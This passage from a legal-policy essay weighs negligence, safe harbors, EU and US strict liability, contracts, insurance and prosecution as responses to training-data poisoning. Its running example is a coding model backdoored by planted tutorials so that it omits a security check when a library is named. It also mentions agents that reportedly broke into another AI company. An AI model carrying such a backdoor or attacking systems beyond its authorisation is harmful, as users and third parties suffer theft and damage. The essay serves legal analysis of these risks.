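Small firms could benefit most from a clear list, because they may not have the staff to design a program themselves. Ohio allows a program to fit a company's resources, and Texas limits its protection to firms with fewer than 250 employees. But the number of employees is a poor guide to how much harm a model can do, since a firm of 50 people could have millions of users. Certification could also be expensive for small firms. TechNet warned that developers might face incompatible schemes in California, Ohio and Connecticut, and large companies could more easily afford to satisfy all three.

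### The case against protection

Critics worry that companies will follow procedures without making their products safer. The Maryland Association for Justice's written testimony on the state's bill, *Civil Actions* (2026), supported giving consumers a right to sue but opposed the presumption because it would reward compliance with "best practices" instead of actual safety. The association represents trial lawyers, who benefit from lawsuits, but its objection applies well to poisoning. A developer could thoroughly document tests of its model's general accuracy and still miss a backdoor, which leaves that accuracy almost unchanged.

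The California Senate Judiciary Committee also argued that, after certification, a developer would have little financial reason to look for new risks, and that certifiers competing for business might lower their standards. The enacted version of SB 813 bars an auditor from accepting payment that depends on the audit's result. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a developer could still choose a more lenient auditor the following year.

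Standards can also go out of date, as the NSA's advice to outnumber poisoned examples with clean data did within a year. Under a rule like Ohio's, a developer relying on the old advice would keep its protection until someone revised the standard, and for up to a year after that. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to decide too early what the rules should be and who should certify companies.

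The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued for a permanent body that could update the standards, so that legislators would not have to write technical rules into statutes. Such a body would be faster than a legislature, but it would still need time to evaluate each new attack. A safe harbor should therefore let a court consider what the developer knew about an attack before the standards addressed it.

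The most serious objection is that victims could lose compensation. A coalition of consumer and children's groups imagined a certified AI drone that accidentally brings down a passenger plane. Under California's original bill, the developer would have owed the families nothing unless it had intended the crash.

A developer that took reasonable care isn't liable for negligence anyway, so a safe harbor that protects it doesn't reduce the compensation victims can recover. Victims lose compensation when the safe harbor requires less than reasonable care, or when a developer gets protection by following the rules only on paper.

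Some business groups oppose these bills for a different reason. The Maryland Chamber of Commerce's *House Bill 712* (2026) called the state's bill uncertain and expansive, even with the presumption, because it would also create a new right to sue. A legislature could avoid this objection by leaving existing negligence law alone and adding only a safe harbor, but that would protect developers without giving victims anything new.

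### What a safe harbor for poisoning would need

A safe harbor for poisoning should name specific data controls. It could start with the inexpensive precautions that reasonable care already requires, such as access limits, source records and tests for guessable triggers. It could then add closer screening for high-stakes uses. The data sheet in the Illinois bill would be useful too, but it describes the data's sources and can't replace checking their contents.

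An independent auditor should test whether the controls work. For example, the auditor could slip harmless marked documents into the developer's incoming data and count how many reach the training set. Ohio's bill sensibly limits protection to the risks that the verifier examined. Under that rule, an audit that covered only the security of the model's weights would not protect the developer from a claim over poisoned data.

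Protection should expire, perhaps after a year, and sooner if researchers publish an attack that defeats the approved controls. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have required certifiers to specify how long a certification lasted and which changes to a model required a new one. A company that updates its model as often as Cursor does could not wait for an audit of each version. The auditor could instead approve the company's data controls and automatic tests, and the company would lose protection for any version it released without using them.

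The developer should also have to report poisoning promptly to its auditor, a public authority and affected customers, which would let some victims learn the cause of their loss. The developer should have to keep the relevant data records and model versions too, so that the victims' case can still be investigated even if the developer is protected from liability.

A developer that ignores a credible warning should lose its protection. Courts already make similar exceptions when they consider punitive damages. Fryc cites a case in which a company had followed industry standards but knew about a remaining risk and failed to warn people or fix it. Ohio's bill likewise penalizes a developer for hiding newly identified risks, but it requires clear and convincing evidence, which is too strict for poisoning cases. The ordinary civil standard would be fairer because the developer has most of the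 evidence.

A rebuttable presumption of reasonable care would be the best form of protection. It should cover financial losses as well as injuries, because otherwise the developer of a coding model would have little reason to take part. In the payment example, suppose the developer had met all these conditions and the attacker had chosen an obscure software library that no competent tester would have tried. The shoppers would probably lose, as they would under ordinary negligence law. But if a customer had reported the faulty payment code a month before the thefts and the developer had done nothing, the presumption would no longer apply.

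## Would strict liability, contracts or suing the poisoner work better?

When a careful developer misses a well-hidden backdoor, negligence law leaves the loss with the shoppers, who did nothing wrong and never chose the model. Strict liability would move that loss to the developer. Companies could also divide the risk among themselves by contract, and victims could sue the person who planted the poisoned data.

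### Strict liability in the European Union

The EU adopted strict liability for defective products in 1985. Its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) extends the rule to software. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A model released earlier stays under the old directive, which does not mention software. But an update that substantially changes a model counts as a new release, so a developer that keeps retraining its model cannot rely on the original date for long.

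The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product whether customers install it or use it online, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It does not treat information as a product, and its preamble gives "the mere source code of software" as an example of information. The developer in the payment example might therefore argue that it supplied only a few lines of code. The shoppers would answer that their complaint is about the model, which is software and reliably produces unsafe code. A court could accept either argument.

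A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider relevant cybersecurity requirements, among other things. If a product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the court presumes that it is defective. Once Article 15(5) of the AI Act applies, a high-risk system with no protection against poisoning would probably be presumed defective. A general warning that the model makes mistakes would not help the developer, because warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

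A poisoned model is almost certainly defective even if its developer was careful, because the test for a defect concerns the product, not the developer's conduct. No customer expects a coding assistant to leave out a security check whenever they name a certain library.

The developer has an important defense if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, and the directive doesn't mention the cost of using it. Hand's formula lets a developer skip a $3 million screening program that costs more than it saves, but under the directive the developer would probably lose this defense if the program could have found the flaw. A backdoor triggered by a library's name is discoverable in principle, however obscure the library, because a tester could try the name, but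 a rare string hidden in a very large model might not be. Member states may remove the defense for particular types of products.

Proof would be much easier than in a negligence case. The shoppers would not have to trace the fault to planted pages or name a precaution that would have worked, because a model that learned the same mistake from careless tutorials would be just as defective. They would still have to prove the defect, their damage and the link between them. Once they presented a plausible claim, the court could order the developer to disclose evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. If technical complexity made proof excessively difficult, they would need to show only that a defect or a causal link was likely. One example in the preamble is a claim that would require the victim to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer could try to rebut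 these presumptions.

The attacker's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the victims. The preamble mentions a third party who exploits a product's cybersecurity vulnerability. In Dittman, by contrast, UPMC remained liable despite the hackers' crime only because the crime was foreseeable.

Despite these advantages, the shoppers would probably recover nothing. The directive covers death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim doesn't use professionally. Financial loss alone does not trigger liability. The company that made the app couldn't claim either, since only natural persons can. The directive would be much more useful to a patient injured by planted medical misinformation, or to someone whose poisoned agent ran a program that wiped their family photos.

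In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate directive that might have helped with financial losses by making fault-based claims over AI easier to prove under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that in October Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led work on the AI Act's amendments, replied that the Act is already a full rulebook. But the Act gives injured people, including the shoppers, no right to damages.

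### Is an AI model a product in the United States?

American product liability is mostly state law, and its strictness depends on the type of defect. If a product departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does, the seller is liable even if it took every possible care. If the design itself is at fault, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence.

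A poisoned model resembles the cracked bottle because the developer never meant it to omit the security check. But a crack usually affects a few bottles, whereas every copy of the model has the backdoor, and the training software worked as designed. The developer would argue that the victims' real complaint is about its choice of data, so they should have to prove that a better choice existed. Contaminated food may be the best comparison, because a bad ingredient can spoil a whole batch even if the recipe was sound, and the seller is still strictly liable.

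The court would first have to accept that the model is a product. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes the leading case, *Garcia v. Character.AI*, which was brought over a teenager's suicide. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida held that the chatbot app could be a product and let claims proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

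Whether software counts as a product is still an open question. In October 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported that OpenAI had asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT is not a product. The shoppers' argument would be easier to make than the one in those cases, because payment code does a job, as a machine part does, and a missing check is a fault in how it works. Even so, strict product liability in most states doesn't cover purely financial loss.

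The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a US Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would settle both points. It defines AI systems as products and lets people sue over harm, including "financial or reputational injury". It counts the selection of training data and any unexpected behavior as part of a system's design. Even a developer that had "exercised all possible care" would be strictly liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous system. Of all the laws and proposals, this bill fits the shoppers' claim most closely. The shoppers would still have to persuade a court that a model that exposes people to theft is "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase courts have mostly applied to physical hazards.

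The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) reports criticisms that the bill's standards are vague, that it would apply to harm from before it became law, and that a defect at the time of sale may be hard to identify in a product that keeps learning. The last criticism is weaker for poisoning, because the backdoor is in the weights from the day of release and a saved copy of the model would show it.

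The bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *AI LEAD Act*, still listed it as "Introduced" in late August 2026, and it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, found it unclear whether the administration would support the bill, given a December 2025 executive order calling for a "minimally burdensome" national AI policy.

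Some people want a broader rule that does not depend on finding a defect. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, proposed applying the law on ultrahazardous activities to advanced AI. Under that law, a company that uses explosives pays for the damage even if it took every precaution. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators from both parties are pushing for civil and criminal liability.

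These proposals suit agents that can attack other computers, including a poisoned agent that runs an attacker's program. They suit an ordinary coding model less well. Courts treat an activity as abnormally dangerous only if it is uncommon and remains very dangerous despite reasonable care, and millions of people now use AI to write code.

### Why strict liability changes how much risky data developers use

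The main economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has good reason to take care but little reason to do less of a risky activity. Courts can check whether a developer verified its files, but they can't easily judge whether it should have used another trillion tokens of unvetted web text. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the remaining harm, so it has to consider whether the extra text is worth the risk.

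Suppose a developer does all the screening that reasonable care requires, and each additional trillion tokens brings less profit than the one before. The figures are invented.

| Unvetted web text | Extra profit | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|
| First trillion tokens | $5 million | $2 million |
| Second trillion tokens | $3 million | $2 million |
| Third trillion tokens | $1 million | $2 million |

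Under negligence, the developer uses all three trillion, because the last trillion still adds $1 million in profit and the developer doesn't pay for the harm. It earns $9 million and the public loses $6 million, for a net gain of $3 million. Under strict liability, the developer stops at two trillion, because the third would add more in damages than in profit. The net gain rises to $4 million.

The example leaves out the benefit to customers beyond what they pay. If the third trillion tokens would give customers another $1.5 million of this benefit, society would be better off if the developer used those tokens, but a strictly liable developer would still stop at two trillion. The example also assumes that victims recover their losses. If only one in ten does, the developer expects to pay $200,000 per trillion tokens and goes back to using all three trillion.

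Strict liability has two other advantages for poisoning in particular. First, a court would not have to decide which screening method was reasonable, a question official guidance leaves vague. The developer, which knows most about its data, would decide instead and pay damages if it was wrong. Second, the developer would gain from inventing better defenses, whereas negligence law rarely requires cutting-edge research.

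The second advantage is that honest warnings would hurt developers less in court. VandeHei and Allen (2026) argue in *Behind the Curtain* that the AI companies that warn most openly about risks create the most evidence that harm was foreseeable, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candor. Victims would need that evidence less if they didn't have to prove carelessness. Punitive damages would still depend largely on what the company knew.

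### Insolvency, small developers and open models

Strict liability can be less effective than negligence because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a small developer has $8 million in assets and faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost the public $1 billion. A $50,000 provenance check would halve that chance and save the public an expected $5 million a year. Under strict liability, the check would reduce the developer's expected payment from $80,000 to $40,000 a year. The $40,000 saving is less than the check costs, so the developer would skip it.

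Under negligence, the same developer might buy the check, because if reasonable care requires nothing more, buying it removes the whole $80,000 in expected liability. This assumes a court would make a careless developer pay for the whole loss, even though the check would have stopped only half of these attacks. The largest developers have far more to lose, so strict liability would influence them more reliably.

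The AI LEAD Act would deal with insolvency by letting victims recover from the deployer when the developer can't pay. In the payment example, a small company with a shopping app would have to pay for the developer's mistake. The EU directive instead allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such victims, preferably without public money.

Publishers of free models earn nothing from each user, can't raise prices to cover claims, and can't recall copies. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might curtail open-source AI. The EU exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but makes a company that builds such software into a commercial product liable for its defects. This division seems sensible because the company earns money from the model and can test it. But it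 is unclear whether a model counts as open source if its publisher releases the weights but keeps the training data private. The AI LEAD Act's definition of a developer makes no exception for unpaid work.

Kahn also suggests that strict liability might lead AI companies to move into their customers' lines of business. A developer that has to pay for what goes wrong in other companies' apps may prefer to build the apps itself, where it can control how they use the model. That could make the apps safer but would leave customers with fewer suppliers.

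### Contracts and insurance

The strongest argument for contracts is that a buyer and a data vendor can specify beforehand which sources are acceptable and what checks the vendor will run, whereas a court applying a duty of care has to decide afterward what was reasonable. Penningtons recommends data integrity warranties, rights to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents, and an explicit allocation of liability.

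A warranty is a promise that something is true. If a vendor warrants that its dataset contains no maliciously altered files and that is false, the developer can usually claim damages without proving that the vendor was careless. An indemnity goes further, because one company agrees to cover another's losses, including those from outsiders' claims. Contract law also covers purely financial loss, the main obstacle in the other claims. If the shopping company refunded its customers, an indemnity could require the developer to repay it.

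A large bank may be able to negotiate audit rights, but a small business like the shopping company generally has to accept the developer's standard terms, which often limit liability to a modest sum. The AI LEAD Act would make unreasonable limits unenforceable. Audit rights would also do little for a company with nobody qualified to examine a training dataset.

The shoppers have no contract with the developer, so its promises to other companies don't directly benefit them. The EU directive prevents companies from using contracts to reduce their liability to injured people. It does allow a manufacturer to agree not to pass the cost back to a very small company whose software it uses, but the victim can still recover in full from the manufacturer. No contract binds the stranger who wrote the planted tutorials, so warranties are much more useful for purchased data than for data from the open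 web.

Insurance could cover damages when the liable company has little money. But ordinary general liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so the shopping company would need a professional liability policy to cover its customers' financial losses. Insurers have begun to exclude AI from both types. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which removes cover for claims arising from almost any use or development of AI. Under that wording, the shopping company could lose its cover because a programmer had used the coding model.

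These exclusions are optional, and some insurers sell separate policies for AI failures, so cover depends on the contract. Insurers have good reason to be cautious about poisoning. They can absorb one customer's losses, but a backdoor in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim in the same week.

### Suing or prosecuting the poisoner

The poisoner deserves most of the blame, and the law treats deliberate harm more harshly than carelessness. The economic loss rule often does not apply to intentional wrongs such as fraud, so it would be less of an obstacle to the shoppers' claim. If the person who planted the tutorials also stole the money, they would clearly have to repay it. If someone else exploited the flaw, the shoppers would need to show that the two had cooperated or that the poisoner intended the thefts.

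Criminal liability depends on how the poison got in. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) concludes that, on a narrow reading, a user who corrupts a model through its feedback channel doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's ban on unauthorized access, because they bypass no technical barrier. But the user probably violates the act's ban on intentional damage, which includes impairing a system's integrity.

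In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read the access provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly, as Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted. The ruling left the act's damage provision in place, and the act lets victims of some violations sue. A developer could therefore have a claim against someone who used thousands of fake accounts to send it corrupt feedback.

Breaking into the developer's server and replacing files is much easier to prosecute because it normally violates both provisions. Publishing a misleading tutorial on one's own website is harder to prosecute because the author sends nothing to the developer, whose crawler fetches the page. A prosecutor could argue that the author caused the transmission by setting a trap for crawlers, but would also have to prove that the author intended to damage a computer. The author could claim an honest mistake,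 and the Constitution protects some false statements as speech.

Intent is easier to prove when poisoners announce it, as the people behind Poison Fountain have done. An artist who uses Nightshade can instead claim to be protecting their own work. If courts treated all misleading web pages as computer damage, they would also threaten people with legitimate reasons to confuse crawlers. It would be safer for courts to focus on people who plant a flaw in order to steal or injure.

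Even a victim with a strong claim can't recover anything from a poisoner nobody can find. Provenance records might lead to a web address registered under a false name, or to a comment that an automated account posted years before the model came out. A foreign government might be behind the attack. There is no widely known prosecution for poisoning a commercial language model, so the threat of punishment probably deters few people now. An attacker who is caught probably can't afford to compensate thousands of victims, and liability insurance generally doesn't cover deliberate crimes. For the same reasons, victims of data breaches usually sue the company that lost their data rather than the hacker.

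### Combining them with a duty of care

The EU directive suggests a sensible division by type of harm. Strict liability suits injuries and property damage from commercial models, because the losses are serious and the developer can include their cost in its prices. It is harder to justify for every financial loss from a general-purpose coding model, since one flaw can spread to thousands of apps and the total losses may exceed what any company can pay. A duty of care is a better basis for those claims. Lawmakers could still borrow the directive's rules on evidence, so that courts would presume a developer had been careless if it refused to disclose its records.

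The law could also require commercial developers with many users to carry insurance or set money aside, which would reduce the insolvency problem. If insurers charged less to developers with good data controls, the requirement might improve precautions before any lawsuit, although insurers have little experience pricing this risk. Contracts could then move the cost to the business best placed to prevent the harm. A developer that compensated victims for harm from flaws in purchased data could recover the money from a vendor that had broken its warranty, and an indemnity could protect an app company that had tested its code properly.

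The poisoner should remain liable, but victims should not bear the poisoner's share when the poisoner can't be found. Suppose a shopper loses $1,000, and a jury assigns 60% of the blame to a missing poisoner, 30% to a careless developer and 10% to the app company. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the shopper gets $400. If the developer is also liable for the poisoner's share, the shopper gets the full $1,000, and the developer can try to recover $600 from the poisoner. That is fair when the developer was careless because it failed to guard against this kind of attack.
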